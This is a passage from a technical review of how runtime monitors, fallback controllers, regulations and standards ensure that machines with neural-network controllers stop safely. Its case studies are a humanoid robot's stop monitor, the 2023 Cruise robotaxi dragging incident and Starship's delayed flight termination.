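0.02e^(−0.35t) + 0.02 m/s,

so it falls from 4 cm/s to about 2 cm/s. If the error exceeds the limit, the monitor disconnects the network for the rest of the run and connects a fallback controller that adapts its correction to the measured error. The fallback is less accurate but copes better with disturbances. A second, wider limit applies while it is in control, and the system shuts down if the error exceeds that one.

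In the main experiment, the robot followed an S-shaped path for 180 seconds. The researchers raised the motor commands by 15% at 82 seconds, and the error passed the first limit. The fallback took over and restored reasonably accurate tracking within about two seconds. (The paper puts the switch at about 80.001 seconds, before the disturbance, which is presumably a misprint.)

This disturbance was unlikely to cause a shutdown. The left wheels were moving at about 0.15 m/s, and if their speed rose in proportion to the motor command, the error would have been about 2.3 cm/s. That is just over the first limit but only half of the second, then about 4.5 cm/s. In the other two experiments, the network and the fallback each drove the robot around a circle without exceeding their limits. Heydari Shahna and Mattila therefore measured the switch to the fallback, but not an executed stop.

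Their algorithm also specifies little about how the robot would stop. In a shutdown, the program ends the operation and generates no further motor command. Depending on its drive, a six-tonne machine might then keep following the last command, brake, or let its wheels turn freely. A proper shutdown test would deliberately exceed the second limit, at several speeds and on a slope, and measure how far the robot travels afterwards.

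The layers are also less separate than those of a monitor-actuator pair. The published algorithm runs the network, the monitor and the fallback as steps of one program, so a freeze could disable all three. The program sets the latch variable to "network in control" when it starts, so a restart would clear the latch unless something else keeps a record. The network uses only the desired speed, but the monitor and the fallback depend on the same speed sensors. If a sensor froze at the desired value, the monitor would detect no error, whatever the wheels' actual speed.

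The error limit could serve as a rough check on a stop. If an operator gradually reduced the desired speed to zero, any remaining motion would count as an error. But like the speed-based standstill monitor described earlier, it would miss slow drift. At just under 2 cm/s, the robot could move more than a metre every minute.

Heydari Shahna's doctoral thesis, *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance* (2025), places this design in a longer line of work on heavy machinery. An earlier version of the monitor shut the machine down whenever the error crossed a limit, whether or not the situation was dangerous. With a fallback added, the machine stays available and shuts down only for disturbances that the fallback can't correct. The thesis presents the same neural-network experiments on the same robot, so it adds no measurement of an actual stop. Heydari Shahna writes that reliability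 and safety need further work before such machines meet the demands of industrial use and certification.

### Checking a neural certificate during operation

The recoverable region is hard to calculate for complicated machines, so some researchers train a second neural network, called a neural certificate, to describe a safe region. A common kind, the barrier function, assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the machine must never move from a state with a non-negative number to one with a negative number. If these conditions hold everywhere, the machine can't reach an unsafe state.

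The certificate is itself a trained network and may be wrong. Checking it in advance for every possible state can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, tested four certificates for a satellite approaching another. An existing tool verified the two smallest in 50 and 253 seconds, found an error in the largest within about 6 seconds, and had no result for the remaining one after two hours.

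Their monitor instead checks only the part of the certificate relevant to the satellite's next movements. At each step, it takes the satellite's current position and velocity and the known limits on its thrusters, and calculates every state the satellite could reach within a set time. If none is unsafe, the monitor does nothing further. Otherwise, it finds the nearby boundary of the certified region and checks the certificate's conditions there. If the conditions do not hold, the monitor issues a warning and can trigger a fail-safe, such as a backup controller. The monitor needs a model of the satellite, but no access to the controller.

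The monitor can miss a fault when it looks only a short time ahead, because the satellite won't reach the affected region in that time. The researchers ran the monitor on 323 simulated approaches from random starting points. With the largest certificate, which was known to be faulty, it found violations in 5 approaches when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

The monitor also has to look far enough ahead to cover the time needed to stop. If the satellite needed 10 seconds to end its approach safely, the monitor would have to look 10.2 seconds ahead, because the method adds two control intervals of 0.1 seconds for observation and calculation. The guarantee holds only if each check finishes within one interval. Henzinger and colleagues report an average of less than 16 milliseconds per step, but an occasional check could still take longer than the 100 milliseconds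 allowed. They expect the monitor to have more work near the edge of the certified region, which is also where a delay would be most harmful.

The experiments ended with the warning and did not test a fail-safe or measure an executed stop. The researchers acknowledge that a fail-safe may react too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe region. If a thruster valve stuck open after the warning, the prediction would be correct but useless. An operator would need a reading from the thruster or a measured change in the satellite's velocity to detect the fault.

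### The stop command that got lost

A monitor often sends its stop command over a communication link, which can also fail. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), presented at a workshop at MIT in March, describes a hazard analysis from Amazon Robotics. It covers a warehouse robot that travels at up to 2 m/s and uses a neural network to detect people and obstacles. The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for commands that would be dangerous if they were missing, wrong, late or applied for too long, even when no component has failed.

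In one scenario from the analysis, radio interference at 2.4 GHz blocks an emergency stop command. The robot's watchdog doesn't trip, and neither the robot nor the sender has any indication that the command was lost. The analysis assumed that the robot doesn't acknowledge commands, so it isn't evidence that Amazon's working fleet has this gap.

In other scenarios, commands arrive too late. If a warehouse runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, the delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot at full speed would travel 36 cm in that time instead of about 4 cm. In another case, 15 people and 8 other robots nearby push the total delay to 116 milliseconds, although every component stays within its specification.

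Negri proposes a separate supervisor that monitors the sensors and the network's performance, and can slow or stop the robot. The receiver of a safety command would have to acknowledge it within 10 milliseconds. If no acknowledgement arrived in time, the supervisor would resend the command up to three times, aiming for 100% delivery within 50 milliseconds.

Repeating the command helps against brief interference. If each of four attempts had an independent 10% chance of failure, all four would fail once in 10,000 times. But interference that lasts 100 milliseconds would block all four, and no protocol can guarantee delivery over a jammed link. The robot therefore also needs to stop by itself if a regular "keep running" signal from the supervisor disappears, just as a fail-safe stop circuit stops a machine when its wire breaks.

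Negri's slides describe a design under development and report no measured stops. Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with 10 robots or a six-month trial with 120. The design would require at least 95% of safety interventions to be effective. The supervisor would track what happened after each one, but the slides don't specify which sensor would show the outcome. The target would also allow one failure in 20, which is far too many if the intervention is the last protection for a person in the robot's path.

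The acknowledgement can't confirm that the robot has stopped, because it arrives within 10 milliseconds, while a robot braking from 2 m/s at 2 m/s² takes one second to stop. The supervisor needs another deadline, perhaps 1.2 seconds after the command, by which an independent sensor must show that the robot is at rest. If it doesn't, the supervisor should treat the stop as failed, cut the motor power by another route and keep people out of the area.

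## Laws and standards for machines with learned controllers, 2023 to 2027

The main European law on how machines must stop is the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It takes effect directly, so member states don't have to turn it into national law, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. The regulation excludes motor vehicles, military machines and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it covers a robot arm in a factory but probably not the Furuta pendulum.

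Annex III of the regulation sets health and safety goals and mostly leaves the technical details to standards. Manufacturers can meet the goals in other ways, but a machine that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially listed for this purpose, counts as meeting the requirements the standard covers. If the state of the art does not allow a machine to reach a goal, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

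### What the Machinery Regulation requires of a stop

| Stop | What has to happen | Explicit duty to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The machine stops safely, and the actuators then lose their energy supply | No |
| Operational | The machine stops with the actuators still powered | Yes, for as long as the stop lasts |
| Emergency | The hazardous process stops as quickly as possible without creating new risks | No |

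The arm's safe stop 2, followed by a standstill monitor, fits the rule on operational stops well. But the rule does not specify what must do the monitoring, so on its own it would allow the neural network that controls the arm to do it. That would be hard to justify under another requirement, that a fault in the control system's hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer would need a separate monitor, or proof that no single fault could make the network both move the arm and report it at rest.

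The regulation doesn't specify how to establish that hazardous motion has ended after a normal stop, so it leaves open the choice, discussed earlier, between a fixed timer and a speed measurement. An emergency stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only allow a restart, without starting the machine.

Several other requirements affect whether a stop works:

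- Once someone has given a stop command, a power cut or a lost network connection must not prevent the machine from stopping.
- No moving part or load may fall during such a failure.
- A failed wireless link must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer has to supply any special equipment that the tests need.

The rule on wireless links would not allow the gap in Amazon's hazard analysis, where the robot keeps driving after interference blocks its stop command. The rule on testing supports the brake tests described earlier because it requires manufacturers to give owners a way to perform them.

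Notified bodies turn such general goals into specific recommendations. VG3's sheet on servo-driven press brakes, which an EU expert group endorsed in April 2026, recommends safe torque off at PL e in Category 4, together with a category 1 stop. It allows PL d for monitoring stopping performance. The monitoring may therefore be one level less reliable than the shut-off, consistent with the older recommendation on diagnostics in single-channel systems.

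### Machines that travel

The duty to monitor an operational stop does not cover driving. Annex III excludes the travelling function from its section on stopping and has separate rules for mobile machines, which must be able to slow down, stop and stay put safely on every surface and slope that the manufacturer allows for. A remote-controlled machine has to stop automatically if:

- its driver loses control
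- it receives a stop signal
- it detects a fault in a safety-related part
- no validation signal arrives within a set time

The validation signal works like the "keep running" signal suggested for Amazon's robot.

The regulation comes closer to requiring confirmation for autonomous mobile machines. Where relevant, such a machine needs a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The person may do this only while they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. The information they receive must give them a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and safe positioning. The machine can't operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

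Whoever orders a stop should therefore be able to see whether the machine has stopped, but the regulation does not require a channel independent of the controller. "Indirectly" could mean through a camera on the robot itself. If its picture froze, the robot would appear to be standing still even if it was moving. Video from a fixed warehouse camera, with a running clock in view, would be better evidence.

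### Self-evolving behaviour and frozen networks

The regulation sets extra rules for control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and the machine must be correctable at all times. Where software performs a safety function, the system must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept for a year. The manufacturer may need these records to demonstrate compliance to an authority.

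These records may still not show whether a stop worked. They cover the software's decisions, and the regulation does not explicitly require measurements of the result to be recorded with them. The records could show that the software ordered a stop at 10:14:03 but not when the arm came to rest. Storing the encoder reading and the contactor feedback with the same time stamps would be sensible, for the same reason that the NRC demanded better records after Salem.

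Self-evolving behaviour also affects who has to assess a product before it goes on sale. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. According to a summary by the European Parliament, a third party must always assess products in the six higher-risk categories listed in Part A of Annex I. One category covers separately sold safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers similar systems built into a machine, and the third party assesses only those systems.

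Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this includes a network whose parameters stay fixed after training. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that it does. On this reading, a capability acquired through learning counts regardless of when the learning took place. The article also notes that the regulation gives no explicit technical definition of the term. Intertek sells assessment and certification services, so it would benefit if more products needed them.

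The recitals of the EU regulation, the numbered explanations at its start, support both sides on whether the stricter procedure covers a frozen network, which can no longer learn. Recital 54 justifies the procedure by the systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. A frozen network is as opaque, and as dependent on its training data, as one that keeps learning. But Recital 55 exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition but arguably not the second, because nobody programmed its functions in the ordinary sense.

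The rest of the text leans towards the narrower reading. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise during a product's life from the intended evolution of its behaviour, and a frozen network's behaviour does not evolve in this way unless someone updates it. If every trained network counted, the words "self-evolving behaviour" would also add almost nothing to "machine learning approaches". But the stated reasons for the rule apply to frozen networks too, so a manufacturer who relies on the narrower reading takes a real legal risk. The European Commission's guide to the regulation may eventually help, but IBF Solutions describes the published chapters as drafts that may still change.

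### The AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with means of human oversight. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to monitor the system's operation, detect anomalies, and interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires more than a stop button, because the system has to halt in a safe state. Cutting power to the vertical arm with a failed brake would not meet that condition. But the article does not mention an independent sensor or any other way to confirm the halt. The duty to enable monitoring could include such a sensor, though a provider might argue that a status display is enough.

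In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended both laws and changed the application dates. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in its Annex III, which include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. They apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

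The amendment moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's product list to which Article 14 does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight, and apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer who sells a robot in February 2027 will therefore have to meet the existing rules on stopping, but possibly not yet the new requirement on human oversight.

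The dispute over frozen networks also affects whether the new AI requirements apply. An AI safety component in a product generally counts as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen network does not trigger that assessment under the Machinery Regulation, and nothing else in the machine does, the AI requirements may not apply to the network.

### Whether a network may perform a safety function

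A network that decides when the arm has to stop raises a different safety question from one that only moves the arm. The Machinery Regulation allows networks to make that decision, subject to the assessment described above. One reason to use them is that a network with a camera may be able to tell a person from a pallet and stop the arm only for the person. A light curtain detects anything that interrupts its beams.

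The case against using AI in safety functions is that its safety is hard to prove. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the UK-based Institution of Engineering and Technology, explains that safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system behaves deterministically and safely across all its functions. The guidance concludes that AI developers will need alternative safety arguments because their methods are very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend. It acknowledges that there are no generally agreed norms for good practice, and recommends a precautionary approach, rather than a ban, where uncertainty exists and the consequences could be severe.

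Testing alone is a weak alternative argument. To show with 95% confidence that a network stays within the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, a manufacturer would need a failure-free test of about

3 / 10⁻⁶ = 3 million hours, or 342 years.

A hundred arms could collect these hours in about 3.4 years if they worked in the same conditions as the arms in later use. If the manufacturer retrained the network, the old hours would no longer be direct evidence about the retrained network.

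ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that the two standards bodies published in 2024, offers a way to sort such cases. As a technical report, it gives guidance rather than binding requirements. Its usage levels describe the role of the AI:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | A network orders a stop when it detects a person |
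| B | A tool for developing that system | A network helps engineers write the safety program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The motion network often drives the axis towards a limit, so the monitor has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | A network schedules maintenance |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are not sufficient for Class II, but developers can identify the properties the technology needs and additional methods to achieve them. No suitable set of properties and methods is known for Class III. The report discusses, as one measure, a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, similar to the runtime monitors in the previous section. ISO and IEC have worked on a successor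 to the report, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440.

A designer can let the network add stops but never cancel them, which is a middle course between trusting it and excluding it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a light curtain misses one person in 10,000 and a camera network misses one in 20. If either can stop the arm and they fail independently, both will miss the same person once in 200,000 times. A cautious designer would claim only the light curtain's 1 in 10,000 and not rely on the extra protection from the camera. The drawback is false stops. At 10 images a second and one false alarm per million images, the network would stop the arm without cause almost once a day.

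This approach needs more care when the network is used to confirm a stop. A false "person detected" wastes some production time, but a false "arm at rest" could unlock a guard door while the arm is moving. The network should therefore be able to keep the door locked, but unlocking it should also require a safety-rated measurement of speed or position.

### The robot arm under these rules

According to the law firm Gowling WLG's summary, *UK machinery legislation*, products in Part B of Annex I need third-party assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully applied harmonised standards. The table shows how this rule applies to the arm's devices if their manufacturers sell them separately. It also includes a camera network that sends a stop command when it detects a person.

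| Device | Place in the regulation | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Motion network | Ordinary control, no safety function | Not because it is a network |
| Stop button | On the list of safety components, but not in Annex I | No |
| Safety logic unit | Annex I, Part B | Only without full use of harmonised standards |
| Contactor | Usually under separate EU law on low-voltage equipment | Not under this regulation |
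| Drive with safe torque off | Part B if its safety electronics count as a logic unit | Only without full use of harmonised standards |
| Holding brake | Not named in Annex I | No |
| Camera network that keeps learning | Annex I, Part A | Always |
| Frozen camera network | Part A on the broad reading, otherwise Part B as a device that detects people | Always on the broad reading, otherwise only without full use of harmonised standards |

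Even when no third party is involved, the arm's manufacturer must assess the risks of the complete machine, including the motion network. If the contactors, standstill monitor and brake test work independently of that network, the manufacturer can use them to argue that the arm stops safely and avoid the dispute over frozen networks.

The company that installs the arm also shares this work. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application. This division makes sense for stopping because the installer chooses the tool, the workpiece and the position of the guards, which all affect how far the arm may travel before it reaches someone.

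Under the European Union's regulation, anyone who later changes the network has to carry out a new conformity assessment if the change is a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain new protective measures necessary. Suppose a factory retrains the motion network and the arm's speed rises from 1.5 m/s to 2 m/s. On the figures used earlier, its stopping distance grows from 0.30 m to 0.50 m. If the factory then needs an additional laser scanner and has to change the safety program to connect it, the retraining probably counts as a substantial modification. If the safety logic already limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, the new network can command 2 m/s but the stopping distance in the original assessment still applies.

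## Robots and vehicles that need control in order to stop, 2023 to 2026

The robot arm stands on a fixed base and needs no power to stay safe once its brake holds the load. Many machines with learned controllers have no such resting state. A drone that loses power while hovering at 20 m hits the ground two seconds later at about 20 m/s. A car that loses only its drive power at 50 km/h keeps rolling. It would travel almost 500 m if friction and air resistance slowed it by 0.2 m/s², but only 19 m if it braked at 5 m/s². A walking robot collapses when its motors stop producing torque. If its hips drop 0.6 m without resistance, they reach the floor in 0.35 s at 3.4 m/s.

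The older rule, to cut the power and check that it is off, fails for these machines because opening the contactor may cause an accident. A controller has to carry out the stop, such as by landing, braking in lane or coming to a balanced stand. In terms of the stop categories, the controlled part of the stop has to work because an immediate power cut can no longer safely replace it. Anyone confirming the stop has to follow a movement that takes several seconds and can go wrong at any point.

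### When a humanoid can still stop

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies which states a humanoid robot can safely stop from. The robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 powered joints, picks up an object from a conveyor cart, carries it to another area and puts it down. When someone orders an emergency stop, a fallback controller takes over and brings the robot to a standing pose, with both feet on the ground and its arms in a default position.

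They define the value of a state x as a probability:

V(x) is the probability that the robot reaches its final pose within a time limit, without failing on the way, if the fallback starts in state x.

A failure is a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. The state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses.

The answer depends on the fallback controller as well as the robot. The researchers trained theirs to reach the standing pose from any starting position without accounting for nearby objects, so it can swing an arm into the cart. This fallback is itself a trained controller, whereas the Simplex architecture uses a simple fallback that engineers trust. The definition also counts a robot as stopped once it reaches the pose, even if it topples a second later, although the researchers chose a stable pose to make this unlikely.

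The researchers propose that a monitor should estimate V(x) continuously and start the fallback when the estimate drops below α. That may be too late, because with α at 0.5, about half of the stops that begin at the threshold would fail. Either α has to be close to 1, or the monitor has to look ahead, as the satellite monitor described earlier does, and trigger the stop while it can still succeed.

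Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a machine with so many joints, and testing failures on a real robot would wreck it. Sun and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on simulated stops:

1. They recorded three runs of the task and picked states at regular intervals.
2. They placed a simulated robot in each state, ran the fallback and labelled the state safe or unsafe according to the result.
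3. They trained the network on these labels and found where its predictions were worst on a separate set of states.
4. They recorded three more runs, picked states densely in the stretches where the network did badly and sparsely elsewhere, and retrained it.
5. They repeated the last two steps up to 17 times.

| Choice of states | Runs | Labelled states | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
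|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Uniform | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Uniform | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

With about the same number of labels, targeted sampling cut the share of missed unsafe states from 21.7% to 12.1%. Part of this gain may come from greater variety, since targeted sampling used 54 runs and the other method used 30. When both used 54 runs, they performed about equally well, but targeted sampling needed 42% fewer labels.

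Unsafe states made up 27% to 30% of these data sets, although the paper presents failed stops as rare events. In most of the unsafe states, the robot's legs were still and its upper body hit something during the stop. The experiment is therefore better evidence about arm collisions near a cart than about falls while walking.

### How far to trust the humanoid monitor

A designer can make the monitor more cautious by changing the threshold. At one setting in simulation, it recognised 99.4% of unsafe states but rejected 38% of safe ones. Moving the threshold by only 0.1 made it accept 98.9% of safe states but miss 18.5% of unsafe ones. This sensitivity is worrying because a small shift in the network's scores in a new building could have the same effect as moving the threshold.

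Sun and colleagues argue that recognising over 99% of unsafe states satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of safety integrity level (SIL) 2. The figure is in the right range, since a rarely used SIL 2 function may fail between once in 100 and once in 1,000 demands. But it covers only the network's predictions in simulation, while a SIL applies to the whole function, including the sensors, the processor, the fallback controller and the way engineers developed them.

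For the real robot, the researchers trained the monitor on 33 recorded runs and tested it on five others. It recognised 94.1% of unsafe states and 70.0% of safe ones. The robot's movements were real, but an augmented-reality headset supplied virtual surroundings and the simulator checked for collisions. The labels also came from simulated stops that began in the recorded states, so the 94.1% appears to measure agreement with the simulator, not with stops that the physical robot performed.

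About 35% of the states in the training data were unsafe. If the same share applied in use, the chance that a state was unsafe despite a "stoppable" verdict would be

(0.35 × 0.059) / (0.35 × 0.059 + 0.65 × 0.70) ≈ 0.043,

or about 1 in 23. That is useful for planning the robot's movements, but not enough to protect someone standing beside it.

The monitor also missed more unsafe states when the researchers raised the friction in the simulation. The share it detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. They explain that the robot's feet normally slip a little during a hard stop, which absorbs some of the momentum. With more grip, the same stop tips the robot over the edge of its feet, a kind of failure that was missing from the training data.

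The monitor is itself an opaque network, so other floors, loads or shoes might cause the same problem without warning. The researchers did not connect it to the logic that switches controllers, leaving that for future work. Because the monitor makes its prediction before the stop, even a perfect version would need to be followed by ordinary measurements, such as body tilt and the pressure under each foot, to establish that the robot had stopped.

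During picking and placing, the monitor often indicated that a stop would be unsafe, but people can still press the button then. Sun and colleagues suggest a recovery controller that first returns the robot to a state where it can stop safely, for example by drawing its arm back from the cart. The stop would then take longer, so people nearby would have to keep far enough away to allow for the extra time.

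### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. The investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator includes a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The taxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the events after the impact were as follows:

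| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | Traction control reacts because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final rest |

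In the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph while carrying out another stopping manoeuvre. After a collision, the software could either stop the car and keep it still or move it to the edge of the road. The second option was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stopped position that lowers the risk of a further crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk in that position need not be minimal.

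The car wrongly chose to pull over because of two errors. Its laser sensors could see little of the pedestrian just before the impact, and its software classified a frontal collision as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, so a health check on the computer would have found nothing wrong.

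The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but didn't identify or track them. The car finally stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. This showed that the car was not moving as it should, though it could not reveal a person. Koopman notes that without this measurement the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. He also disputes Exponent's description of the second stop as immediate, because Cruise's own definitions describe that mode as slowing down gradually. The car took three seconds to stop from less than 8 mph, which supports his point.

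A simple check for movement could have triggered the brakes much sooner. If the car accelerated at 1.5 m/s² and a separate monitor allowed no more than 10 cm of movement after a collision, the car would have crossed that limit after 0.37 s. With another 0.1 s of delay and braking at 5 m/s², it would have moved about 20 cm in total instead of 6 m. Such a monitor doesn't have to detect a person under the car, but it must enforce the stop even when the driving software orders the car to move.

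Cruise's staff also had trouble establishing what the car had done. Shortly after midnight, its communications team drafted a statement for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. The car had stopped, but it moved again after a twentieth of a second, and the 14-second video they had did not include that movement. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood along the car's path, but the first company-wide message about the dragging came at 3:45 a.m. A recording meant to confirm a stop should therefore continue until someone releases the vehicle.

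Exponent worked for Cruise and removed much technical detail from the published version. Koopman recommends assuming that the documents show the company in the most favourable light. But the timings above are unfavourable to Cruise, and Koopman relies on them too.

### Permission to move

The car's software stopped the car and then started it again, relying both times on the same mistaken interpretation of the collision. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. At least one of them had seen the pedestrian land on the bonnet, so a short wait would probably have prevented the dragging. Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote assistance after a collision. It should not move at all until the position of every pedestrian or other vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath, is unambiguous.

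Permission to restart therefore needs its own check, separate from the check that the vehicle has stopped. For a driverless vehicle, the equivalent of a factory machine's separate start button could have three conditions:

- the reason for the stop no longer applies
- sensors or a person can account for everyone who was near the vehicle
- an authorised person, or logic separate from the driving software, releases the brake

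The second condition is the hardest to meet. A clear camera picture is weak evidence if the software has just lost track of someone. If a person was close to the car before the impact and no sensor can find them afterwards, it is safest to assume they may be underneath. A camera below the car could help, but dirt might cover it, so an unclear picture should count as a refusal.

Keeping a car stopped can also cause problems. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise because its stationary cars blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged a design that moved cars out of the way quickly. A car that has stopped on a railway crossing also has to move soon. These cases are a reason to give a remote operator a quick way to release the car, rather than letting the car release itself after every collision.

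Rescuers need a firmer guarantee that the car will stay still. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep it still while they freed the pedestrian. The crews' safety depended on staff hundreds of miles away and on software that had already moved the car once. An exterior switch that disconnects the drive and applies the parking brake would let rescuers secure the car themselves.

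Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving system. Cruise estimated that a collision of this type with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It updated the collision detection software, and with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Road tests could hardly confirm such a remedy, because by the rule used earlier for neural networks, showing with 95% confidence that the failure occurs less than once in 10 million miles takes about 30 million miles of driving without that failure. A monitor that holds the car still after any collision is easier to test, because engineers can order the car to move after a simulated impact and see whether it does.

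### Starship's late break-up

A system with no learned controller can also stop late. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on its first full test flight. According to Elon Musk's account in Foust's *Starship after the dust settles*, the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds after lift-off. It later began to tumble.

The safe state for a rocket that has left its course is to be broken up before it can reach people. Explosive charges tear open the tanks, and the propellant normally burns almost at once. According to a letter from the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023), a rocket's automatic safety system issued the destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay". (Foust writes that controllers sent the command.) Musk put the delay at about 40 seconds, during which a rocket moving at 500 m/s would travel 20 km.

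The journalist O'Callaghan reports in *Aerospace America* that SpaceX said all the detonators had fired as expected. A sensor on the detonators would therefore have read correctly but misled observers about whether the rocket had broken up. Musk said that the rocket needed a much longer explosive cord and that thicker air at lower altitude had probably helped to break the rocket up. When O'Callaghan wrote, no official public account explained exactly what had gone wrong.

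Automation sped up the decision to terminate the flight, but not the breakup of the rocket. A human safety officer typically takes three to five seconds to decide on termination, according to a NASA official whom O'Callaghan quotes, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. The time saved was small compared with the 40-second delay. The charges can fire only once, so engineers can't fully test the rocket's own system before the flight and have to use other hardware to find out how much explosive it takes to break the tanks. SpaceX's 63 corrective actions included more analysis and testing of the safety system. The company later said it had made the system more reliable, SpaceNews reported.

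### Five checks for a controlled stop

A monitor for a controlled stop has to check that the manoeuvre starts on time, progresses as expected, reaches the intended state and stays there. If any check fails, the monitor has to trigger a cruder stop. The table suggests how this could work on a car and a humanoid.

| Check | Driverless car | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start within a deadline | The car begins to slow within half a second | The joints begin moving towards the stopping pose |
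| Progress within an envelope | Speed stays below a falling limit, and the car stays in its planned path | Body tilt and foot pressure stay within limits |
| Arrival | The car is at rest in the planned area by a set time | The robot is upright and still, with weight on both feet |
| Hold | The car stays within a few centimetres until its release | The feet don't move and the body doesn't lean |
| Backup | A separate circuit brakes the car in its lane | The robot lowers itself to the ground |

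The hazard should determine how quickly the system must stop, and the monitor has to start timing when a separate sensor detects the danger or a person presses the stop button. Exponent calculated that the Cruise car could have avoided the pedestrian if it had requested braking at least 0.78 s before the impact. It requested braking only 0.25 s before, about half a second too late. A monitor that starts timing when the driving software orders a stop would miss that delay.

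The progress check can use a speed limit that falls over time, like the monitored stop of a motor drive. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s should start braking 0.3 s after the command and slow by 3 m/s², which would stop it after 19.7 m. If the brakes deliver only 2 m/s², it would need 28 m. A monitor that allows 0.5 m/s more than the planned speed would detect the weak braking 0.8 s after the command, when the car has covered 7.75 m. If an independent emergency brake takes another 0.2 s to act and then slows the car by 6 m/s², the car would stop after about 15.7 m, which is shorter than planned. However, the harder braking could injure a standing passenger or cause the car behind to run into it.

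Arrival and hold need separate deadlines because a machine can pass the first check and fail the second, as the Cruise car did within a twentieth of a second. On a car, the standstill monitoring described earlier for motor drives can check the hold. A humanoid also uses energy to hold its position. If it draws 200 watts while standing and has 100 watt-hours left, it can stand for half an hour at most. A long hold should therefore end with the robot sitting down or hanging from a support, while it still has enough power to get there.

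Cruise defined degraded states for its cars that form a sequence of backup stops. With a moderate fault, the car pulls over. If it loses part of its main driving system, it slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. If it loses the whole system, it stops quickly in its lane. Each step needs less from the controller but leaves the car in a worse place. Cruise linked these steps to equipment faults, but a failed stop check could trigger the same sequence.

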